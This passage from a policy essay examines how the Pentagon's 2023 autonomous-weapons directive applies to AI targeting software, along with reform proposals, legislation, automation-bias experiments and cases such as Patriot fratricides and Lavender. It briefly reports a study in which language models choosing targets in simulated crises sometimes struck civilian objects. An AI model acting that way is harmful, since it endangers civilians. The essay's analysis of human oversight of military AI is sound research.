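- supervised defences that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases or crewed vehicles, if they target only equipment
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again against equipment only
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming

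The exemption for weapons that defend drones dates from 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" is a broad term, since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be said to defend it. The outlet also pointed out that enemy tanks count as equipment but usually have people inside.

The 2023 revision also extended the exemption for bases to networked defence, in which the weapon is away from the base it protects. This is the exemption closest to a kill web. Breaking Defense noted that such a weapon could save lives if an enemy jammed the network before a missile attack, but could also kill people if a fault set it off with no supervisor present.

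The revised policy also no longer includes the 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to choose new targets if they lose contact. Some of that protection may remain indirectly, because a weapon intended to choose its own targets after losing contact would presumably have an autonomous mode and need a review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version barred waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that restriction, though a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

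It is hard to tell how strict these rules are in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. In early 2023 the Pentagon told campaigners that it couldn't comment on specific weapons.

### Software that fires nothing

In 2023 the Pentagon added a clause that excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the Directive, which relies on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms to define "weapon system". The clause usefully exempts systems such as self-driving fuel trucks from review by three senior officials, but it may also exempt the software that decides what every weapon in a kill web does.

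Suppose the software picks target 4, assigns weapon 6 and sends the coordinates straight to a launcher, which fires. Together, the software and the missile meet the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, because they select and engage a target with no further human intervention. Neither meets it alone, since the software has no warhead and the missile only goes to the coordinates it is given.

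The best argument for treating them as a single weapon system is that the definition depends on function. Aegis, the American warship system, also combines radar, computers and missiles, and nobody treats its computers as a decision aid when they fire the missiles automatically. The exemption for networked defence suggests that the drafters expected some weapons to have parts in different places. Negotiators in Geneva have taken a similar approach with the phrase "functionally integrated".

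However, the parts of Aegis stay together on a ship, whereas a kill web might join an Air Force satellite, an Army command post and a Navy missile for nine minutes and never combine them again. The Directive has each service or agency submit its own weapons for review, and no single service owns this combination. It is also unclear what reviewers would be approving. The reviews would never end if every new combination counted as a substantial change, but if none did, one approval could cover weapons and targets that the reviewers had never considered. They could approve the software for a fixed list of weapons and targets, but the kill web would then lose some of the flexibility that makes it useful.

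Pentagon guidance must require officials to document a decision that a weapon doesn't need senior review, but the Directive has no similar requirement for a decision that software isn't a weapon system. According to Horowitz, the Directive also doesn't cover early research, so experiments such as DASH would probably fall outside it anyway. Public documents don't make clear how the Pentagon classifies Maven or Agent Network.

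### One program, four settings

In the earlier example, orchestration software offered a commander three plans for attacking ten targets with eight weapons. The same software could run at four settings. The table classifies each setting on the assumption that the Pentagon counts the whole web as a weapon system.

| Setting | What the commander does | Class under the 2023 Directive | Senior review |
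|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks three plans | Picks one | Semi-autonomous | Not needed if there is no autonomous mode |
| Preselects one plan | Clicks to approve it | Semi-autonomous | Not needed if there is no autonomous mode |
| Starts the top plan after 30 seconds | Can veto it | Autonomous, probably operator-supervised | Needed |
| Attacks any launcher or radar in an approved zone | Sets the zone beforehand | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if she can stop it in time | Needed |

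If the web isn't a weapon system, the Directive doesn't apply to the software at any of these settings. It would still apply to each weapon attached to the web, but a missile that flies to given coordinates raises few questions by itself.

When the software ranks plans and the commander picks one, the commander selects the eight individual targets in that plan. The classification is the same even though the software found the targets, put them in order and discarded thousands of alternatives.

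Preselecting a plan doesn't change the classification, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't depend on how many options the operator sees or how long she looks at them. The duty to allow human judgment still applies, and an interface that hid the images and the discarded plans might breach it. But the senior officials wouldn't review the design, so the service that built it would have to notice any breach itself.

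The system is autonomous because it strikes when the 30-second countdown ends unless the commander stops it. Letting the time run out doesn't count as selecting the targets, since the definition includes weapons that an operator can override. The commander has less than four seconds to check each of the eight strikes. If that isn't enough time to prevent unacceptable damage, the system shouldn't count as operator-supervised, though it would need the review either way. The exemption for intercepting missiles heading for a base wouldn't cover an attack on launchers inland.

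In the approved zone, the commander has chosen a place and a class of targets but no specific target group. Suppose she instead tells the software to destroy the four launchers at the quarry whenever weapons become available. The system is then semi-autonomous, even if nobody monitors it, because she selected the targets. The Directive has always treated homing missiles this way. Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop during the attack therefore doesn't determine how the Directive classifies the weapon.

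At every setting, the software does the same work before the commander acts. It fuses the thirty detections, misclassifies the farm truck as a launcher and scores the same plan highest. If the approved zone contains all ten targets and the commander always accepts the top plan, the same eight weapons hit the same eight targets at every setting.

It still matters whether a strike plan waits for the commander's click or proceeds when a countdown ends, because a countdown can run out and people can be killed while she is on the phone. But a designer can take a system out of the autonomous weapon category by replacing the timer with a button, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons has the same loophole.

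If software with all four settings counts as a weapon system, the Directive doesn't let a contractor call it semi-autonomous just because headquarters use only the click. A system with an intended autonomous mode outside the exemptions needs the review regardless of how forces usually use it. Adding such a mode later would also require a review, and commanders may not switch to unapproved autonomous uses on their own. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the Pentagon's definitions as imprecise because many weapons fit more than one, depending on their mode. The rule on modes makes it harder to use that overlap to avoid the review, but it applies only to weapon systems.

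### Two proposals for a new line

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. It argues that the Directive's definition already depends on function, but that people still apply it to drones and missiles. Its new definition would cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether that agent is inside a munition or in the software that commands one.

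This would settle how to classify the countdown and the approved zone. Nobody could argue that the software was exempt because the warhead belonged to another system. Bondar and Mande add that the definition should match the White House's approach, which treats AI as layers of technology and places accountability at every level of command.

The proposal is less clear about software that needs a person's click before it acts. Such software would not be an autonomous weapon under the new definition, because a person still intervenes. Yet the paper also proposes that the Directive cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include software that only ranks targets, and perhaps software that allocates fuel among squadrons. The Pentagon would have to choose between the new definition, which excludes most of today's targeting software, and the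 broader wording, which would cover much of the software used in a headquarters.

Bondar and Mande also want the United States to build orchestration software quickly, but a broader definition could slow that down. Developers of such software may change its algorithms every few weeks, and each substantial change could require another senior review. Automated testing, which the Directive already encourages, would reduce the work for testers but not for the three officials.

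The paper's evidence from Ukraine supports only part of its case. Delta, the Ukrainian battle management software, combines data from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, keeps drones out of one another's way and streams video with AI analysis. These functions make Delta important to the war, but they don't include selecting targets. In the typical strike the paper describes, a commander is still "making the engagement call". The paper only forecasts that software will eventually take over that decision, though it makes sense to write the rule before then.

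Tan, writing for the legal website Just Security, would keep the definitions and clarify how they apply. He imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which scouts found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they may, the drones have to decide which tanks belonged to the formation the commander selected. The same problem could arise with the four launchers at the quarry if they drive away while the commander is asleep.

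He also asks the Pentagon to explain where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit. This modest approach would let contractors, Congress and allies keep using the Directive's terms while the Pentagon added examples. But examples may not be enough to settle how long after the tanks scatter the group ceases to exist. Any fixed number of minutes would be arbitrary, and a number that suited tanks would not suit ships.

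A clearer definition of a target group also wouldn't help with software that falls outside the Directive. Tan himself expects that autonomy may come to reside in a network of connected platforms, which could put pressure on definitions focused on the weapon system. Bondar and Mande give a similar reason for changing the definition.

The proposals are compatible. The Pentagon could keep its definitions, clarify "specific target group", and add that software which assigns targets to weapons is part of the weapon system it commands. The countdown and the approved zone would then need a review. Software that ranks or preselects plans would still not need one, but the duty to allow human judgment would clearly apply to it. These changes wouldn't solve the problem of combinations that change every nine minutes or define "appropriate".

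### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and required yearly reviews of the policy after that. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". The memorandum refers to AI systems rather than weapon systems, which could justify a wider scope, but it doesn't mention software that recommends targets or require the Pentagon to change any definition.

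The memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and critics fear that the Pentagon will treat the senior review as one of them. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. Republican Senator Mike Rounds said that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. If he is right, an annual review of the policy is sensible, though designers would find it hard to follow definitions that change every year.

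The deadline passed on 3 September. As of 4 December 2026, there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, and Vincent's 2 December article on its plans for autonomous warfare doesn't mention one. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove that the Directive is unchanged. Until the Pentagon publishes a new version, outsiders can't know whether it will cover recommendation systems. Under the memo that Vincent obtained, the organisers of Autonomous Warfare Command had to send implementation guidance to the forces by 4 December.

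### Limits set by vendors

The same memorandum bears on a dispute between the Pentagon and its suppliers, in which Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, although they may grant exceptions for up to a year.

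The case for this is strongest against a company that could switch off a model during a battle. Bondar and Mande want the military to own its orchestration software partly to protect it from the decisions of chief executives. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But a supplier may know better than a general where its model fails, and a contract term can set a limit that public policy lacks. It is less clear whether the memorandum prohibits terms of use that a company has no technical means to enforce.

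Vendors' limits can have the same gap as the Directive. If a contract bars a model's use only in "fully autonomous weapons", an officer could use the model to list 1,000 targets and approve them one click at a time without breaching the contract.

### What Congress has done

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the revision (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new Directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and who is responsible for reducing the harm that such systems could do to civilians. Gallego therefore treats recommendations as the same kind of danger as weapons, which the Directive doesn't. He requested answers by 26 June and hadn't received any when he spoke to NOTUS that month.

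Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving the Directive's requirements. The Pentagon must give its reasons, describe the weapon and state how long it expects the waiver to last. The law also covers any directive that replaces this one. But if officials decide that a program isn't a weapon system, the Directive's review doesn't apply, so they have no waiver to report.

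The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 goes further than the Directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Directive requires designs that allow people to exercise judgment, while the bill would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" it. Clicking to approve an unread plan would not satisfy that requirement. Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The bill would write the senior review into law, so that the Pentagon couldn't abolish it by revising the Directive. At the same time, the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

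According to NOTUS, another provision would require appropriate levels of human judgment when the military uses AI to plan attacks. Ranking three plans for a commander is surely part of planning an attack, so this provision would apply even to the settings that the Directive regulates most lightly. NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't explain what that judgment would involve. The Arms Control Association lists several required features, such as supervision, manual control and a way to stop the system, but these don't describe how carefully anyone uses it.

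The bill may not become law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that a vote to open debate failed in the Senate on 14 July, and that the Senate hadn't taken the bill up again by mid-November. The House had passed its own version, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a new Congress with Democratic majorities will start again. Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the committee that wrote the Senate's autonomy provisions, co-sponsored the bill on which most of them are based.

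## Whether a commander's approval is a real decision

A bill before the Senate would require the Pentagon to ensure that its people exercise judgment over the use of force. Enforcing that rule would mean distinguishing an officer who judged a plan from one who merely clicked to approve it, but their log entries can be identical. An approval is nominal when the person who gives it has the authority to refuse but lacks the time, information or understanding to judge the plan. Experiments on people who take advice from machines and a few cases from war give some idea of how easily this happens, but none involved a commander choosing among plans for a kill web.

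### Two errors and sensible trust

Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine without enough checking, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a commander approves a strike because the software has labelled the target a launcher, although the image on her screen shows a farm truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, nobody checks a barn because the software hasn't flagged the launcher inside.

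Sometimes the people on duty have little chance of noticing what the software has missed. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot air defence battery failed to intercept it. Army investigators blamed a timing error in the software, which made the tracking less precise the longer the system ran. A more alert crew might not have helped. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the case to argue that the usual explanations of military accidents overlook how armed forces buy and develop software.

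Relying on software can be reasonable. Suppose the software labels vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time, and a tired officer working alone is right 80 percent of the time. If she can't check the labels, she does best to accept them all, which cuts her mistakes from 20 in 100 to 5. Her trust becomes automation bias when she accepts a label that the evidence in front of her contradicts, or checks less than the stakes and the software's record warrant.

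But an officer who sensibly accepts every label also catches none of the five mistakes, so her approval is nominal even though she isn't biased. Much of the debate treats automation bias as the whole problem, as if an unbiased officer's approval were always a real decision.

People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed.

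### What the experiments measured

The experiment closest to a kill web concerned the Tomahawk cruise missile. In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a version that operators could redirect in flight, and expected to launch up to 128 in a single strike. When a new target appeared, someone would have to choose which missile to send. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested how much of that choice to give to software. Sixty-four engineering undergraduates trained for about an hour and a half, passed a quiz, and used paper mock-ups of the operator's screen. One version showed only data about the missiles, while the other also marked the computer's suggestions. The test revealed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not reliably improve performance. The researchers kept automation of the retargeting decision to a minimum.

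Cummings and Guerlain accepted letting software rule out missiles that had too little fuel or the wrong warhead. They objected to letting it choose the best of the remaining missiles, because an operator may have information that the software lacks. She might have heard that another target will probably appear soon, or that one missile's communications are failing. If she only confirms the software's choice, she skips the steps at which she would have considered this information.

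Later experiments used simpler tasks and many more people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Horowitz is the former official who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Directive.) In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received an AI's or a human analyst's opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

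Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, so a one-day training course might do the same. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

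In 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. The public did so in 9.0 percent. These seem to be percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. For the easier rounds in which it was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates the risk of following it at about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

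The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and concludes that aversion was the more common problem. This is doubtful. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject almost nine in ten of its correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer, so had nothing to change.

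Another pair of experiments found far more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants briefly saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, which was random, then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, and the experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. When the robot disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and 423 people online did so in 67.3 percent. Accuracy fell from 72 percent before any advice to 54 percent after the robot disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65 to 41 percent online.

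The gap between these results and the cadets' 8 percent may have a lot to do with whether people could check their answers. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, but Holbrook's participants could not see the mark again. Those who gave in to the robot had also been less sure of their first answer. If so, a commander who opens the drone images is like the cadets, while one who sees only the word "launcher" and a percentage is like the people who deferred to a robot that answered at random. The studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible reading.

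People may defer to human advisers as readily as to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated headquarters for three months, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then faced a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, in almost equal proportions for robot and human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The dilemma had no correct answer, and every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answer just because they were asked again. Still, the result gives some support to the Pentagon's comparison of software with a staff, but it also raises doubts about how independently commanders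 judge their staff's advice.

### How far students stand in for crews

Of these participants, the cadets are closest to the officers who would approve strikes, but they are still students. On simple identification, the West Point results suggest that lay people follow wrong advice about twice as often as cadets. But the cadets also did much better in practice rounds, knew more about AI, and took the survey three years later than the lay people did. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but acknowledge they can't prove that military training made the difference. They want the experiment repeated with sergeants and with officers later in their careers.

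Experience could change the results in either direction. A crew that has worked with a system for a year may have seen it fail and know when to doubt it. But the crew may also have seen 5,000 correct alerts in a row and grown complacent, which is less likely for a survey participant who sees only ten recommendations. Real officers also get tired and have superiors waiting for an answer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found that interface design contributes to automation bias even in users as highly trained as airline pilots.

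There is even less evidence about people who review the output of language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models rather than reviewers, letting three of them choose targets in 90 simulated crises. All three sometimes attacked civilian objects. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Google's Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. These were general-purpose models, now well out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about what the Pentagon uses. But a reviewer would have had almost four times as many civilian strikes to catch in LLaMA's plans as in Gemini's, and the buyer, not the reviewer, chooses the model.

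Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another. The same caution applies to these experiments. They show that people will follow bad advice about a single object, but they don't give a rate that can be applied to Maven.

### Patriot in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them, had about a minute to respond, and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that Patriot crews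 learned to react quickly and to trust the system. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed if the crew had waited.

On 2 April another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the system showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters told the battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched without a separate order to fire.

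Horowitz and Kahn describe the two losses as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made easier by the habit of defaulting to automatic settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2005. It found the operating procedures too automated for skies with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

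The Tornado case is more troubling for anyone who relies on human approval, because a crew did decide to fire, and they decided correctly by the standards of their training. They had a minute to act and a screen that showed a missile, so they had little reason to refuse. A rule requiring human consent might have saved the F/A-18, but it would not have saved the Tornado.

CSET compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concluded that doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into an organisation, or reduce it. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that after the 2003 losses an Army general, Michael Vane, asked how to "establish vigilance at the proper time". It said such accidents happen because people who have been passively watching a computer can't take charge quickly enough. John Hawley, who worked on Patriot for the Army, wrote in a paper for the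 Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that he had become less optimistic about using such systems safely. He thought the technology might be the easiest part to fix.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's use of two decision-support systems in Gaza is the most disputed case. According to press reports, Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants. The Gospel recommended buildings to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine now produced 100 in a day. Reviewers who had handled about one target a week would then have had to handle 100 in a day.

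In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong. Reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If these figures are right, the list included about 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants, and one reviewer could have checked the whole list in just over 200 hours.

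The army denied this account. It said that it didn't use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviews lasted only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. Setting that threshold is a real and important human decision. A commander who accepts identifications that are 90 percent certain has accepted roughly one mistake in ten before anyone reviews them. But her decision doesn't show that anyone judged the evidence against each person. Logs of what reviewers opened, and for how long, could settle much of the dispute, but outsiders have only the officers' testimony and the army's statements.

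### A thousand plans

Suppose software proposes 1,000 plans, of which 5 percent, or 50, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 30 percent of the errors stop 15 wrong plans and let 35 through. Reviewers who look harder will catch more, but they will probably also reject more of the 950 sound plans. The rates in this table are invented to illustrate that tradeoff.

| Reviewers | Wrong plans caught | Wrong plans approved | Sound plans rejected | Plans approved |
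|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Catch 30% of errors, reject 2% of sound plans | 15 | 35 | 19 | 96.6% |
| Catch 60% of errors, reject 4% of sound plans | 30 | 20 | 38 | 93.2% |
| Catch 90% of errors, reject 20% of sound plans | 45 | 5 | 190 | 76.5% |

Raising the catch rate from 30 to 60 percent stops 15 more wrong plans but also rejects 19 more sound ones. Raising it from 60 to 90 percent stops another 15 wrong plans but rejects another 152 sound ones, about ten for each wrong plan stopped. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on the target. If the commander rejects a sound plan to strike a radar on a hill, it can be resubmitted the next day with better pictures. If the target is a launcher that is about to fire, rejecting a sound plan may lead to deaths on the commander's own side.

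Suppose the software improves until only 1 percent of its plans are wrong. Out of every 1,000 plans, reviewers who still catch 30 percent of errors and reject 2 percent of sound plans would stop 3 wrong plans and about 20 sound ones. Nearly nine in ten of their rejections would be mistakes. Their superiors would notice, and the reviewers would learn to reject less. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

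If the catch rate then fell to 10 percent, reviewers would stop one wrong plan and let nine through for every thousand plans. That is still far fewer than 35, so the better software would save lives, but the reviewers would contribute very little to that result. Improving the software reduces wrong strikes but also weakens the claim that a person decided on the strikes.

### Why a composed plan is harder to check

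Participants in the larger experiments judged one object at a time and chose between two answers. Each plan in the ten-target example contains eight strikes. If each strike independently has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the plan has about a 15 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. A reviewer can't confirm that the plan is sound by checking only two of the eight strikes.

Some mistakes also appear only when strikes are combined. One strike might close the north road out of a village at 04:10, and another might hit a junction on the south road at 04:15, just as families who have turned back from the north arrive there. An officer who examined either strike alone would see nothing wrong. To catch such mistakes in a plan of eight strikes, she would have to consider how the strikes in each of the 28 pairs interact, as well as the sensors and relays they share.

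Rejecting one target can change the rest of the plan. If the commander removes one of eight targets, she frees a weapon and perhaps a relay drone, and the software may reassign both and change three other strikes. She then has a new plan to review. A commander with doubts about one target has to weigh them against another round of checking and the possible loss of seven strikes that looked fine, so refusing is much harder than it would be with a single target.

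The commander also can't judge a plan without some idea of the alternatives, and the software may have discarded a safer plan that she never saw. When it preselects one of the three plans on her screen, choosing a different one takes effort and perhaps a justification. In the mosaic wargames of 2020, players tended to accept the software's packages without much question, even though they weren't under fire.

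### Remedies and their evidence

Requiring an officer's consent to a strike, instead of allowing a veto, protects against inattention more than against misplaced trust in the software. Under a consent rule, no strike happens if the officer is distracted. But Cummings and Guerlain thought that automation bias could arise under either arrangement, because the operator would have skipped the same earlier steps.

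Another proposal is to have people judge before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues recommend this, citing a study in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. But their own participants also committed to an answer first, and most still reversed it. The West Point cadets answered first too, and they usually kept their answers. Judging first probably helps people who have evidence and does little for those who are guessing. A commander can't compose her own plan from 10¹⁸ possibilities before looking at the software's, but an analyst could look at the images of target 7 without its label and say what she sees.

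Some indirect evidence supports showing rejected options. In the experiment by Tossell and colleagues, about half of the cadets who had followed the first recommendation returned to their original answer after hearing the opposite one. The researchers suggest presenting competing values together. The result may also mean that people follow whatever they heard last, in which case the order of the options on the screen would matter a great deal. Kahn and colleagues report that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output themselves.

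A headquarters could test reviewers during ordinary work by slipping one false plan with a known error into every hundred, blocking its execution, and counting how many of these plans the reviewers catch. Airports similarly add images of fictional weapons to the X-rays that screeners check. The count would also show whether the method was working. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that occasional errors would keep people more alert than a perfect record does. However, the experiments with cadets and lay people didn't test this method, and in a real battle each false plan would take time from a real one. Officers who suspect a test might also hesitate over a genuine plan that looks odd.

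Only training has direct evidence from a military sample. The results are encouraging, but other differences between West Point cadets and other people could also explain them. The content of training matters more than the hours. Patriot crews had plenty of training, but it taught them to trust the system. People who train with a flawed tool may also learn its errors. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified items with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the AI was gone. Training should therefore include cases in which the software fails and the trainees find out that it did.

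### Signs of nominal approval

Requiring a person's approval makes a system easier to defend in public, so governments have a reason to keep an approval button whether or not the person pressing it exercises any judgment. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every country.

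Review time is the easiest sign to measure, once someone has worked out how long a proper check takes. If opening the images for eight targets takes 30 seconds each, a proper review needs at least four minutes, so an officer who usually approves in 40 seconds can't have looked at them all. A long review is weaker evidence, because she may have been doing something else. Variation in her review time from plan to plan is more informative. An officer who is judging each plan should spend longer on a launcher beside a clinic than on a radar alone on a hill. If both take her 40 seconds, she probably isn't weighing the difference.

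Logs can also show whether the commander opened the evidence, removed a target or asked for a different weapon. But a commander who expects to be blamed for a bad strike may open every image just to leave a record, so inspectors could question her a few minutes after she approves a plan about what was in it. If she can't say what a particular target was or why it was on the list, her approval was nominal.

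A low rejection rate doesn't by itself show whether a commander's approval is a real decision. If 0.5 percent of plans are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects only 0.5 percent of them. A good staff may also have fixed bad plans before the commander saw them. The overall rate doesn't measure what matters, which is whether the commander rejects the plans that are wrong.

Mixing deliberately flawed plans in with the real ones would help show whether reviewers are making real decisions, and so would a change in the software. For example, reviewers might catch 30 percent of wrong plans and reject 2 percent of sound ones. If a bad update doubled the share of wrong plans from 5 to 10 percent, their rejections would rise from 34 to 48 per thousand plans, even if nobody told them about the update. Reviewers who kept rejecting 34 would not be responding to the plans' content. The test stops working if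 commanders set a target for the rejection rate, because officers can meet it by rejecting a few sound plans each day.

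## How much time a faster battle leaves for judgment

An officer who approves eight strikes in 40 seconds may be careless, or she may have no more time. Military writers call the speed of a battle its tempo, which can mean either how long a single strike takes from detection to impact or how many strikes a headquarters handles in an hour. The two can change separately, and the second matters more for how long an officer can spend on each strike.

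### Where the minutes go

The table shows how long a strike on target 4, a real launcher, might take. The planning times are the ones Henley reports from the Air Force's third DASH experiment, with the software's time of under a minute rounded up. The other numbers are invented.

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes with software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing (finding and identifying the target) | 5 | 5 |
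| Communication (passing the target on) | 10 | 1 |
| Planning | 19 | 1 |
| Legal and command review | 6 | 6 |
| Weapon flight | 12 | 12 |
| **Total to impact** | **52** | **25** |
| Assessment afterwards | 8 | 8 |

The software halves the time to impact. Review takes six minutes in both columns, but its share of the total doubles from 12 to 24 percent. A commander with new software may therefore feel that her lawyers are delaying the strike, although they are no slower than before. She could let them take 33 minutes and still hit the launcher as soon as she would have by hand.

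Published accounts suggest that handling data and coordinating forces cause much of the delay. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through the images its satellites took in a day. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps took 743 minutes to get data on a target, an inflatable tank, to a Marine missile system. Brigadier General John Cogbill said in 2024 that the same step now took less than a minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The 2020 time may have been unusually slow, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the corps' first Maven experiment in 2020 "did not go especially well".

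Air strikes take longer to prepare. The air tasking cycle, which assigns aircraft and crews to missions, needs 72 hours' notice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could shorten the cycle greatly, but they see access to data as the main obstacle because individual units keep much of it in slides and spreadsheets.

None of these delays comes from a commander taking time to decide. Probasco includes seeking and granting permission in a list of slow manual steps that Maven helps with, but the list gives no times. The figures therefore don't support the premise that human approval is the slowest step in a strike, though it could become the slowest as software shortens the others.

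### Seventy-two seconds

The time that reviewers can spend on each plan follows from a simple formula:

time per plan = reviewers × minutes available ÷ number of plans

The 18th Airborne Corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope Maven will help units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If 20 people divided those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

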